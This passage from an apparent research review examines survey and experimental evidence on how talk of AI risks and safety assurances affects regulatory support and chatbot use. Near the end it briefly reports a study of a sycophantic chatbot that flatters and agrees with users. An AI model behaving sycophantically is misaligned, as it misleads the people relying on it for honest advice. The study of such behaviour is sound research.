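These figures are correlations from the summer of 2023, and they probably overstate how much a message can change support for safeguards. Someone who already wants a ban may call AI risky to justify it. The questions on risk and bans also shared an agree–disagree format, so a habit of agreeing may have inflated the correlation. A survey can avoid this by making people choose. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to compare pairs of proposed regulations. For example, one might aim to protect people from AI's harms and the other to strengthen innovation.

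The electricity experiment suggests how much the 2023 survey could exaggerate the effect of perceived risk on support for rules. The negative texts worsened people's view of AI's effect on the environment by about half a standard deviation. If support for rules had followed this view as closely as it followed perceived risk in the survey, it would have risen by about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.5 × 0.49), but it rose by about a tenth of one. The comparison is loose because the two studies measured different worries and different rules.

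Support for safeguards also depends on who people think should deal with the danger. In the 2023 survey, trust in government went with more support for slowing AI down, but only when comparing people with equal trust in AI companies and AI. Without that adjustment, trust in government went with slightly less support or was unrelated to it, because people who trust the government tend to trust the companies too. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of Europeans' answers, found that one of the strongest predictors of support for legal rules was whether people thought existing EU regulation adequate. Interest in AI and awareness of the EU's rules were not directly linked to support.

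Roniger found a similar gap among Republicans, who saw more risk from AI than others but supported regulating it less. A message that only frightens such people may do little to raise their support, since they are already worried. If these patterns are causal, a campaigner would do better to explain that current rules don't cover a danger and that a particular new rule would help. The hope article did something like this, and it produced at least as much support for a regulator as the fear article.

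### How much support is left to win

By 2026, large majorities of Americans already wanted safeguards. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported making companies disclose safety test results, 55% of them strongly, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. With 89% already in favour of disclosure, a message can add few new supporters, although it could still strengthen existing support.

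Such figures depend on how the question is worded. *The AI Safety Majority*, an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across different descriptions of it. The institute is an advocacy group, but it published its least favourable wording along with the rest. The description alone changed support by up to 19 points, so campaigners may gain as much from choosing which safeguard to propose as from choosing which harm to describe.

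Trippenbach and colleagues accept that most people already favour regulation, but argue that the public lacks a sense of urgency. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Politicians can safely ignore a rule that nine in ten voters support if hardly any of them would change their vote over it.

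An experiment that measures only agreement with regulation can therefore miss the effect campaigners care about most. The FrameWorks Institute asked people how much a candidate's position on AI regulation would matter to their vote, but its published graphs omit the answers. Roniger came closer to measuring this effect. People who read the fear article or the hope article were slightly but significantly more likely than the control group to say that they would look for more information about AI's risks and talk to others about them in the next six months.

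## The view that people worry about AI and use it anyway

Worry about AI may have little to do with whether people use it. Someone can think AI is bad for the world and still ask a chatbot to rewrite a letter, just as many people who worry about the climate still drive to work. If so, messages about AI's harms could increase support for safeguards while barely reducing uptake.

### Use has grown while opinions have stayed poor

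The case for this view rests mainly on American surveys. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026 for the non-partisan Pew Research Center. It found that 49% used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used one every day. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while only 16% expected a positive one, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Gottfried said of Americans, "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it" (quoted in The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026).

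In 2024 Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, but in 2026 it asked whether people ever use one. The new wording is unlikely to have inflated the 2026 figure, because it should exclude people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, whom the old wording could include. Pew has also asked since 2022 how often people interact with AI of any kind. Gottfried and colleagues found that 36% did so at least several times a day, up from 27% in August 2024.

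Concern about AI fell between 2023 and 2025 while use rose, and the two rose together only in the following year. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. That year, 9% thought AI does more good than harm, and 52% saw equal amounts of each.

This history supports the view better than a steady rise in both worry and use would. The share of Americans using ChatGPT rose by 11 percentage points in the year to 2025, when attitudes were improving, and by 10 points in the year to 2026, when they were worsening. If opinions of AI strongly affected uptake, growth should have slowed noticeably in the second year, unless something else sped it up.

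### Whether the same people worry and use AI

Two national percentages must add up to more than 100% to prove that some people both worry about AI and use it. In Pew's survey, the 49% who use chatbots and the 40% who expect AI to harm society add up to 89%, so in principle they could be entirely different people. But 71% in the same survey thought that AI would make their personal information less secure. That 71% and the 49% who use chatbots add up to 120%, so at least 20% of adults use chatbots despite expecting this, which is about four in ten chatbot users.

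In *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected AI to harm society, both the highest shares of any age group. So in this group too, at least 14% must both use chatbots and expect harm.

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29. Overall, 42% said AI made them anxious, compared with 28% of those who used AI every day and 60% of those who never used it. We can use these figures and the size of each group to estimate more closely how much the anxious people used AI.

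| | Anxious about AI | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily | 15% | 27% |
| Use AI less often | 58% | 60% |
| Never use AI | 27% | 13% |

Nearly three-quarters of the anxious young people used AI at least occasionally, as the view predicts. But they were about half as likely as the others to use it daily and twice as likely never to use it. Anxiety may have led some of them to avoid AI, or using AI may have made people less anxious.

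Differences between men and women show a similar pattern. In Pew's survey, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to harm society, but 47% of women and 50% of men used chatbots. Two years earlier, the gap in use had been 11 points. It narrowed even though women remained more worried, which is hard to explain if worry about society decides whether people use AI. This also limits how far we can apply the British finding that worried women used AI less, which came from surveys in 2023 and 2024. However, men were still more likely than women to use a chatbot every day (27% against 20%), so worry may affect how often people use AI more than whether they use it at all.

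### Risk to society and risk to oneself

The usual explanation is that people separate the risk to society from the risk to themselves. Using a chatbot is a personal decision, so on this account it depends on the personal risk, which most people think is smaller.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found a large gap of this kind in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey. In October 2025 they asked 2,519 American adults how risky and how beneficial generative AI would be. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, create text, images or other content. The table shows the share who answered "very" or "extremely".

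| Generative AI will be... | Risky | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| for society | 40% | 22% |
| for the average American | 32% | 19% |
| for me personally | 23% | 21% |

People saw much less risk for themselves than for society but about the same benefit. Nearly twice as many people saw high risk for society as saw high benefit for it, but for themselves the two shares were almost equal. Someone who answers this way has little personal reason to avoid chatbots.

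In the German survey, people's answers about risk to themselves and to society were almost perfectly correlated, but people can rank AI developments in the same order on both scales and still give lower scores for the risk to themselves.

Part of the gap is reasonable, because some harms, such as false news during an election, damage society without much affecting any one person's life. People also thought the average American was at greater risk than they were themselves, which is harder to explain. They may be too optimistic about themselves. But if AI seriously harms a minority, such as people in certain jobs, the average risk could be high while most people correctly expect little harm.

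People may also not know about the personal risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of text-to-image programs by Oppenlaender and colleagues. Participants generally knew about dangers to society, such as job losses, but were "oblivious" to personal ones, such as legal trouble over copyright. If this is common, messages about personal risks would be new to more people than messages about societal risks, and might discourage use more.

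The gap also appears in expectations about work. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026), a paper for the Phoenix Center, a Washington policy institute, analysed the answers of 5,145 American workers to a Pew survey. In this sample, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only about 40% expected a major impact on themselves.

Ford then compared heavy users, who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, with everyone else.

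| Expect a major impact on workers generally? | Light users who expect one on themselves | Heavy users who expect one on themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 49% | 59% |
| No | 9% | 9% |

Heavy users who expected a major impact on workers were more likely to expect one on themselves. Ford considers three explanations for the gap between what people expect for others and for themselves. If experience makes AI's effects more vivid, the gap should be narrower among heavy users. If heavy users reassure themselves by thinking of AI's failures, it should be wider. If people always think they are less exposed than others, it should not change with use. He concludes that the results support the first explanation, and that the gap will close as more people gain experience of AI.

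That conclusion goes too far. The survey took place in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so few of the heavy users could have had much experience with chatbots. It asked about a "major impact", which can be good or bad, and heavy users might expect AI to change their jobs for the better. They may also have jobs that AI is more likely to change, and Ford accepts that he can't distinguish this from his own explanation.

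If Ford is right, though, the gap can't be what lets heavy users keep using AI, because theirs is the narrowest. The usual explanation also fits young adults poorly. In the 2026 Pew survey, 37% of those under 30 expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and 20% for the better, yet nearly a third of this age group used a chatbot every day.

A better explanation may be that people consider whether avoiding AI would protect them or anyone else. Avoiding chatbots keeps people from giving private information to a company or acting on a wrong answer, but it will not save a job that AI threatens. This would explain why many people who expect AI to harm them personally still use it. It would also explain why texts about AI's electricity use, which each person can slightly reduce, lowered how much participants in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment expected to use chatbots.

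Non-users' own explanations are compatible with this. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried et al., 2026) asked them about five possible reasons. The most common major reason was lack of interest (60%), followed by concern about how companies would use their personal information (54%) and distrust of chatbots' accuracy (45%). Only 29% said that not knowing how to use one was a major reason, and 3% feared that others would judge them. People can avoid the privacy and accuracy risks by not using a chatbot. However, none of the five reasons was about jobs, the environment or society, so the survey can't show that those worries matter less. People can also agree with a listed reason that had little to do with their decision.

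### What trying a chatbot does to opinions

Worry and use may also occur together because using AI changes what people worry about. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia tested this in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), an experiment run in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults. Participants did three tasks that resembled office work: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about AI, their jobs and politics.

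The researchers had predicted that people who used ChatGPT would be more afraid of losing their jobs to technology and would think worse of AI. But people in the ChatGPT group were no more worried about their own jobs, and they saw AI as more beneficial to themselves and to society. They were also less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity.

They were nevertheless more supportive of progressive social policy, such as unemployment benefits and help with retraining, and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who found ChatGPT useful expected to gain from it while others might lose, and wanted the state to help those others. The researchers developed this explanation after their predictions failed, so it needs a separate test.

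People who had used ChatGPT were less likely to want the government to restrict AI. If this effect lasts, growing use would increase support for helping workers whom AI displaces but reduce support for some safeguards, making it harder to campaign for limits on AI.

The experiment's age and sample limit what we can conclude from it about 2026. Everyone who took part already had a ChatGPT account, so it does not show how someone who has avoided chatbots would react to trying one. A typical participant took about 28 minutes and gave their opinions during the same session. Any pleasant surprise at what ChatGPT could do may have faded since, as these systems became familiar.

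More recent surveys suggest that regular use does not keep people enthusiastic. In *The AI Paradox*, 44% of young daily users said AI made them excited and 38% said it made them hopeful, down 18 and 11 points from a year earlier, while their anxiety and anger had hardly changed. Daily users were still much more positive than non-users, only 4% of whom were excited. These findings are consistent with the British experiment, which compared people who had just used ChatGPT with people who had not. Use can make people like AI more than they otherwise would, even while opinions are falling among both users and non-users.

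### Using AI more carefully

Concern could also change *how* people use AI, which a survey that counts users would miss. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Access to Realized Affordances*, interviewed 42 undergraduates at three universities, one each in China, Japan and Mongolia. The students worried about privacy, wrong answers and losing the ability to think for themselves. Many kept using AI but gave it less personal information, checked its answers against other sources, or reconsidered how much of their work to give it. One Mongolian student did not worry much about privacy because "I don't really ask personal things". Some Mongolian students switched to English because they found the answers in their own language poor.

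Concern did not always make students more careful. One Chinese student admitted that AI made reading research papers much faster but left their work less rigorous. With 42 interviews, we can't tell how common either reaction is. We also can't tell whether the students became careful because they had heard about AI's harms or because they had noticed its mistakes themselves.

People may also be aware of a danger in general but not recognise it in the system they are using. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, the survey of 139 mostly technology students described earlier, compared students' concern about named dangers, such as bias, with the risk they saw in descriptions of AI systems that did not name a danger. Students in AI-related subjects were more concerned about the named dangers than students in other subjects, yet they saw less risk in the described systems and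 were more willing to adopt them. The comparison is weak because only 23 students came from other subjects, but it suggests that someone can sincerely worry about biased AI and not think of bias when a job-matching site ranks them.

A point-of-use warning is meant to close this gap by reminding people of a danger while they are using the system. It could reduce use or, much better for users, leave use unchanged but make people less likely to accept wrong answers.

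An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which answers people reject. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of each, or 72 right and 18 wrong. One warning leads the user to check answers and catch half of the errors they would have accepted, leaving 72 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Another makes the user suspicious of everything, so they accept only 45% of all answers, or 36 right and 9 wrong. In an experiment that counted only wrong answers, the two warnings would look equally effective, although the second halves the number of right answers the user accepts and might eventually discourage them from using the chatbot.

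A general caution such as "this chatbot can make mistakes" does not identify which answers are wrong, so it can't do what the first warning does unless users have the time and knowledge to check. Most people also already know that chatbots can make mistakes. In the Wisconsin survey, 74% agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53% said they had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real. A caution that doesn't change people's view of the risk should have little effect on use, and perhaps little on mistakes.

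Warnings about less familiar dangers may have more effect. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues showed 960 Americans imaginary failures of an AI system, based on real incidents. Participants widely recognised failures they could see in an answer, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of problems in how developers collect and use data. Many people would therefore learn something new from a notice explaining how a company might use their conversations. Privacy is a major reason non-users give for avoiding chatbots, so such a notice might reduce use as well as change how people use chatbots.

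### Whether use would have grown faster

Concern may be reducing AI use even though use is rising. Chatbots became more capable, search engines began to put AI summaries (which 60% of Americans now read) above their results, and more employers introduced AI at work. Any of these could have raised use while messages about AI's harms held it back. Measuring the effect of those messages would require knowing how much people would have used AI if they had heard less about its harms, which no survey can observe.

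Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 330 used chatbots in 2024. Over the next two years, half of the 670 non-users hear news about AI's harms, and no existing user stops using chatbots. These numbers are invented, but the town's total use matches Pew's national figures.

| Effect of the news | Share who start, among those who heard it | Share who start, among those who did not | Users in 2026 | Users in 2026 if nobody had heard it |
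|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 24% | 491 | 491 |
| Puts some people off | 20% | 28% | 491 | 518 |

In both cases use rises from 33% to 49%, so a national survey would look the same. In the second, though, the news has stopped about one in seven of the people who would otherwise have started using AI (27 of 188).

Asking people what they had heard about AI and comparing the groups would not be enough to show the effect of messages about its harms, because people who follow AI news tend to be more interested in AI to begin with. In Pew's survey, 20% of those who had heard a lot about AI expected it to benefit society, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little, while similar shares expected harm (39% and 41%). The difference in expected benefit does not mean that hearing about AI's harms makes people more optimistic.

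Comparing age groups helps a little, because concern rose more in some than in others, and most among adults under 30. The table shows Gallup's figures on this group's opinions beside Pew's on its use of ChatGPT. The earlier Pew figures come from Digital Scholarship's *34% of U.S. Adults Have Used ChatGPT* (2025), which quotes Pew.

| Americans aged 18–29 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
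| Use ChatGPT | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| Think AI does more harm than good | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

Between 2024 and 2025, concern rose by nine points and use by 15, which supports the view that people worry about AI and use it anyway. The following year, concern rose by 11 points and use by only three, and that rise in use could easily be due to chance.

Older groups adopted ChatGPT much faster that year. Use rose by 14 points among people aged 30 to 49, by 12 among those aged 50 to 64 and by 9 among those aged 65 and over. Concern rose in all three groups, but by less than among the young.

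Fewer young people had yet to start using ChatGPT, but this explains only part of the difference. Among people aged 30 to 49, the share who did not use it fell by about a quarter, from 59% to 45%. Among those under 30 it fell by about 7%, from 42% to 39%, the smallest proportional drop of any age group. But the last people to adopt a technology may be the hardest to persuade. Young people may also have moved to other chatbots, and the change in Pew's question may have affected them most, because more of them had tried ChatGPT and could have stopped using it.

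A second survey found slower growth among the young. Gallup's *Voices of Gen Z* (2025) reported that 47% of Americans aged 13 to 28 used generative AI at least weekly. A year later the figure was 51% among those aged 14 to 29, which Gallup treats as essentially unchanged. The Walton Family Foundation (2026), which helped to pay for the research, said growth had "slowed to a crawl". The survey asked about AI in general, so young people switching from ChatGPT to a rival can't explain the slowdown.

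Over the same year, the share of school pupils who could access AI tools on a school computer rose from 36% to 49%. Easier access should have increased use, so something may have counteracted that effect.

Young people also came to see less benefit in AI, as the affect heuristic would predict. Among those with jobs, the share who thought AI's risks at work outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48%. Among all young people, the share who agreed that AI helps them finish work faster fell by ten percentage points, to 56%. However, their use of AI stopped growing but did not fall.

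These trends are too weak to show that worry caused the slowdown, but they are a reason to doubt that worry makes no difference. Any effect probably falls mainly on people who have not yet started using AI. Pew found that 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. The remaining third, about one in six American adults, said they might or were not sure. Messages about AI's harms could still dissuade them. Some of the 67% may have been put off chatbots by what they had already heard.

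## The view that talk of safety can raise use

There are two arguments that talk about AI safety might increase AI use. The trust argument is that many people avoid AI because they don't trust it, so assurances about testing, rules or oversight should make them more willing to use it. The advertising argument is that warnings of catastrophe attract users, because a technology that could end civilisation must be extraordinarily capable.

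The trust argument has some experimental support. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, texts describing a technology's risk as low also raised its perceived benefit. But assurance messages about AI rarely describe the danger as small, and more often say that somebody is keeping it under control.

### What people say would make them trust AI

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They ran the survey at the University of Melbourne with partial funding from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on managing AI. They asked whether each of eight safeguards, such as monitoring a system's accuracy, would make people more willing to trust the system. An average of 83% agreed. The most popular safeguard was the right to keep one's data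 out of the system (86%), and the least popular was a check by an independent third party (74%).

It is easy to agree with such a statement, and few people would say that monitoring makes them trust a system less. The more useful finding for the trust argument is that 83% of people were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country. If rules reassure people, many have yet to hear about the rules that would reassure them.

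Gillespie and colleagues used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates several linked relations at once, to find out which factors are associated with accepting AI. In their model, beliefs about AI affect trust, and trust affects acceptance with a weight of 0.43. Each belief also has a direct link to acceptance. A belief's total effect on acceptance is its effect on trust multiplied by 0.43, plus its direct effect.

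| What people believe | Through trust | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are adequate and institutions will use AI well | 0.62 × 0.43 = 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| AI brings benefits | 0.23 × 0.43 = 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| They understand AI and can use it | 0.11 × 0.43 = 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| AI carries risks | −0.08 × 0.43 = −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

If these links were causal, raising people's confidence in institutions would increase acceptance about five times as much as an equal reduction in perceived risk would. That would support the use of assurance messages, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

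The belief with the largest total combines the view that current laws make AI safe with confidence that governments, technology companies and other organisations will use AI in the public's interest. That confidence is close to trust in AI itself, so the weight of 0.62 may partly reflect measuring the same attitude twice.

In the survey, 43% of people thought that current rules were adequate, but only 17% were aware of any. At least 26% must therefore have approved of rules they had never heard of, and they were probably reporting a general feeling about AI or their government. High earners were more likely than low earners to think regulation was sufficient (69% compared with 28%), and far more likely to use AI.

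Finally, "acceptance" in this model means approving of AI's use in society, which is different from using it. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Over the next two years, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. Trust fell in most of the countries, worry rose, and people's opinion of the rules did not change. Trust may still have affected how fast use grew, but many people evidently started using AI without trusting it.

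The reasons employees gave for not using AI also suggest that reassurance would do little to raise use at work. About 27% never used AI there, and 58% of those said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their job. Only 12% of the non-users, or about 3% of all employees, said they didn't trust the tools, though 15% to 20% of non-users said so in some rich countries, including the United States. Reassurance may do more outside work, since around half of the American non-users in Pew's survey gave privacy or accuracy as a major reason for avoiding chatbots.

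### Trust in governments

Rules can only reassure people who trust whoever makes them. In Ipsos's 2025 figures, reported by Stanford HAI, an average of 54% of people across 30 countries trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The share was highest in Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%) and lowest in the United States (31%) and Japan (32%). In Britain it was 39%. News of a new law might therefore reassure most Singaporeans but not most Americans.

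The American figure depends partly on the question asked. In a 2025 Pew survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI *effectively* and 47% did not.

Countries with more trust in AI also report more use of it. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. However, Stanford HAI notes that online surveys in emerging economies overrepresent young, urban and educated people. Its own data on whole populations show adoption rising strongly with national income per person, so the countries whose survey respondents trust AI most are generally not those where the largest share of the population uses it. Differences between countries are therefore poor evidence for the trust argument, but they don't show that trust is irrelevant, because income, internet access and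 the quality of AI in the local language could easily hide its effect.

### Seeing the risks and accepting AI anyway

The trust argument usually assumes that reassurance works by making AI seem less dangerous. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a Chinese study, challenges this assumption. It proposes that people can have "vigilant trust", meaning that they are open to AI while watching for what could go wrong. Interviewers visited households across China between October 2024 and February 2025, and the main analysis covers 6,617 adults. They used seven-point scales to rate AI's benefits, its risks and the acceptability of eleven uses, from household robots to virtual companions.

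People who saw more benefit in AI were much more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.49). Those who saw more risk were also slightly more accepting (0.11). Both results held when the researchers controlled for trust and for how well people understood AI, with weights of 0.30 for benefit and 0.06 for risk.

The researchers also separated several kinds of trust in automated systems. The belief that such systems follow principles like honesty and fairness is probably closest to what an assurance message tries to create. People who held this belief more strongly saw more benefit in AI, but not less risk. People who believed more strongly that the systems mean well did see less risk, but in this sample seeing less risk did not go with greater acceptance. If these links are causal, an assurance message would increase acceptance by making AI look more useful, and could do so even if it did not make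 AI seem less risky.

The researchers suggest several reasons why people who see more risk might be more accepting of AI. People who think hard about AI may notice both its dangers and its advantages, or people may give more weight to the benefits than to the risks. Risks may also seem a normal part of progress in a country where the state promotes AI. Another explanation could be risk compensation, in which people take more risk when they believe that the authorities have a danger under control.

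Another possible explanation, as with the Dutch survey on health chatbots, is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The researchers also left out 3,677 people, more than a third of the valid sample, for answering "do not know" to key questions. These people probably knew the least about AI and may be the most easily put off by news of its dangers. Perceived risk had no significant link with acceptance of the least familiar AI products.

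The link between risk and acceptance is also weak outside China. It was −0.08 in the 47-country model, and among Dutch people who considered asking a chatbot about their health, perceived risk mattered much less than perceived benefit. None of these studies randomly assigned people to hear about a safeguard, so they can't show the effect of an assurance message.

### Showing people a certificate

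*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12.4% on experiments within surveys. Experiments on safety labels have produced mixed results.

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that a label made people more willing to use AI. In the study, 302 Swiss adults rated, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to use AI for low-stakes uses, such as choosing music, and high-stakes uses, such as a medical diagnosis. They then learned about a certificate that companies earn by passing an outside audit, and rated the same systems again as if the systems had it. Willingness rose by 8.4 points for high-stakes uses and 4.6 for low-stakes uses. Even with the certificate, people were less willing to use the high-stakes AI (about 61) than the low-stakes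 AI without one (about 72).

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label, which was green if they met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI to a high degree and red if they met them to a low degree. People trusted products with better labels more, found them more acceptable and were more inclined to use them. Advertising slogans such as "Listens. Thinks things through." made no difference.

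In both studies, participants could easily guess what the researchers were testing. The Swiss participants rated the same AI twice, and the only new information the second time was the certificate. Pfeuffer's participants saw every colour of label several times. Some participants may have raised their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. The Swiss study also had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label.

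Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, avoided this problem by showing each person only one version. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. One group had an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second was told that TÜV, a German body best known for inspecting cars, had certified the AI. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the AI worked correctly, and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

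| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested | Invested nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | 5.4% |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | 6.2% |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | 7.5% |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | 3.1% |

Neither form of assurance significantly changed trust in the AI or the sum invested. Tausch and colleagues nevertheless ask in their title whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", because the median investment was €65,000 with the verified AI and €50,000 with the others. Medians can differ this much when many people choose round numbers, and the researchers' test found no significant difference (p = 0.417).

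The experiment can't rule out a useful effect, though. The verified AI received about €4,300 more than the AI with no information, with a margin of error, by a rough calculation, of €7,600 either way. The wording may also have weakened the reassurance. The text about the TÜV certificate said it did not ensure that the AI worked correctly, and the text about the proof said it did not ensure appropriate processes. Real certificates have similar limits, but few companies would state them next to the logo.

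Participants reacted much more strongly to the adviser's results. At the end, half learned that the investment had gained 10% a year and half that it had lost 3%, and the two groups' trust then differed substantially. A good record may reassure people more than a certificate, but people who have never used AI have no record of their own to go by.

The wording of an assurance may affect general impressions more than particular decisions. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for AI in cars that called it either "trustworthy" or "reliable". Those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be easier to use and credited it with more goodwill, but their judgments of specific driving scenarios did not differ significantly from those of the other group. Since nobody read a neutral text, the study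 shows only how the two words compare.

Reassurance could also backfire by reminding people of a danger they had not considered. In the investment experiment, trust was slightly lower and refusals slightly more common with the certified and verified AI, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The three groups had seven, eight and ten refusals. In the Swiss study, changes in willingness varied widely between participants, so the label probably put some of them off even though the average rose.

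Labels that warn of harms have a small effect in the other direction. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. A notice saying only that it was an AI made no difference. Two more explicit warnings, about its sycophancy and about the effects of this, lowered people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. The effect may have been small partly because these people had used the chatbot, unlike those who rated invented fridges.

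### Gains for one product and gains for AI

A label can make one product more attractive without increasing the overall use of AI. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one, so a green label raised a product's rating compared with no label, and a red one lowered it.

Suppose three voice assistants have no labels, 100 different people consider each one, and 30 in each group buy it. If a regulator then labels one assistant green, one yellow and one red, and they sell 40, 30 and 20, total sales are still 90. The labels help people choose better products without increasing use. If labels are voluntary, only the maker of the green-rated assistant will want one. Sales would then be 40, 30 and 30, and total use would rise to 100, at least until people began to treat a missing label as a bad sign. Pfeuffer points out that people often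 can't tell whether a product without a certificate failed the test or was never tested.

A developer that becomes known for careful testing, or for refusing to release a dangerous model, may gain users. Some of them may be people who had avoided AI until then, while others may have left a rival, much as an energy label moved people from one chatbot to another in Klesel and Messer's experiment. The developer's own figures would look the same in both cases. To tell whether its reputation had increased the use of AI overall, we would need to know how many of the new users had not used AI before, and whether rivals lost users at the same time. Counting accounts would not be enough, because someone who starts using a second chatbot without giving up the first appears in both companies' totals.

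Pfeuffer's results give some reason to doubt that a safety label improves a company's wider reputation, because the labels changed what people thought of a product but not of its brand. The brands were invented and participants saw them only briefly, so the result might differ for a well-known company.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe advertise AI

Some critics see AI companies' talk of catastrophe as a tactic. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. He compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who fought regulation by calling for more research whenever scientists found harm. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future threats so large that present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look minor. They can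 then claim that only the makers of such dangerous systems know how to control them.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 listed discrimination and similar problems as the risks of AI and did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission was talking about existential risk, and a few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This timing fits his argument but doesn't show that the warnings caused the change. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about catastrophe reduced the public's concern about present harms, though politicians may react differently.

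Kayser-Bril's argument is about escaping regulation. The advertising argument adds the claim that the warnings also attract customers. His own comparison with the nuclear industry counts against that claim. He notes that the industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe, so its executives evidently did not expect fear of a meltdown to help sell reactors.

People who issue the warnings can reply that many of them have nothing to sell. The non-profit Future of Life Institute published the call for a pause in 2023, and academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it alongside the executives. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google that year and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Executives who warn of catastrophe find the objection harder to answer because they profit from AI. They usually say that they believe the danger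 is real, and that if someone is going to build such systems, it should be people who worry about them.

A warning about AI can raise or reduce its use whether or not the warning is sincere, so the motives of those who warn do not show which effect a warning will have. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who would gain if AI became more popular, complains that the warnings do damage.

The advertising argument is right only if warnings of catastrophe make people believe that AI is more capable and that belief makes them use it more.

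In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one. But a person can believe that a future AI might help someone build a weapon without expecting today's chatbot to write a better letter. Warnings may also make AI look worse while making it look more powerful. Texts about high risk lowered the perceived benefit of nuclear power and other technologies, even though people did not doubt that nuclear reactors were powerful.

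The evidence that belief in AI's capability raises use is weaker and comes only from surveys. In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, people who thought automated systems competent were a little more accepting of AI, with a total weight of about 0.09, nearly half of it through perceived benefit. The statement they rated was simply that automated systems are competent, and agreeing with it is very different from thinking that AI could wipe out humanity. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, people who thought AI developments more likely saw slightly more risk in them (a correlation of 0.21) and slightly more benefit (0.14). Even if the link with benefit were causal, a warning that raised people's expectation of these developments by half a standard deviation, which is a large shift, would raise perceived benefit by only 0.07 standard deviations.

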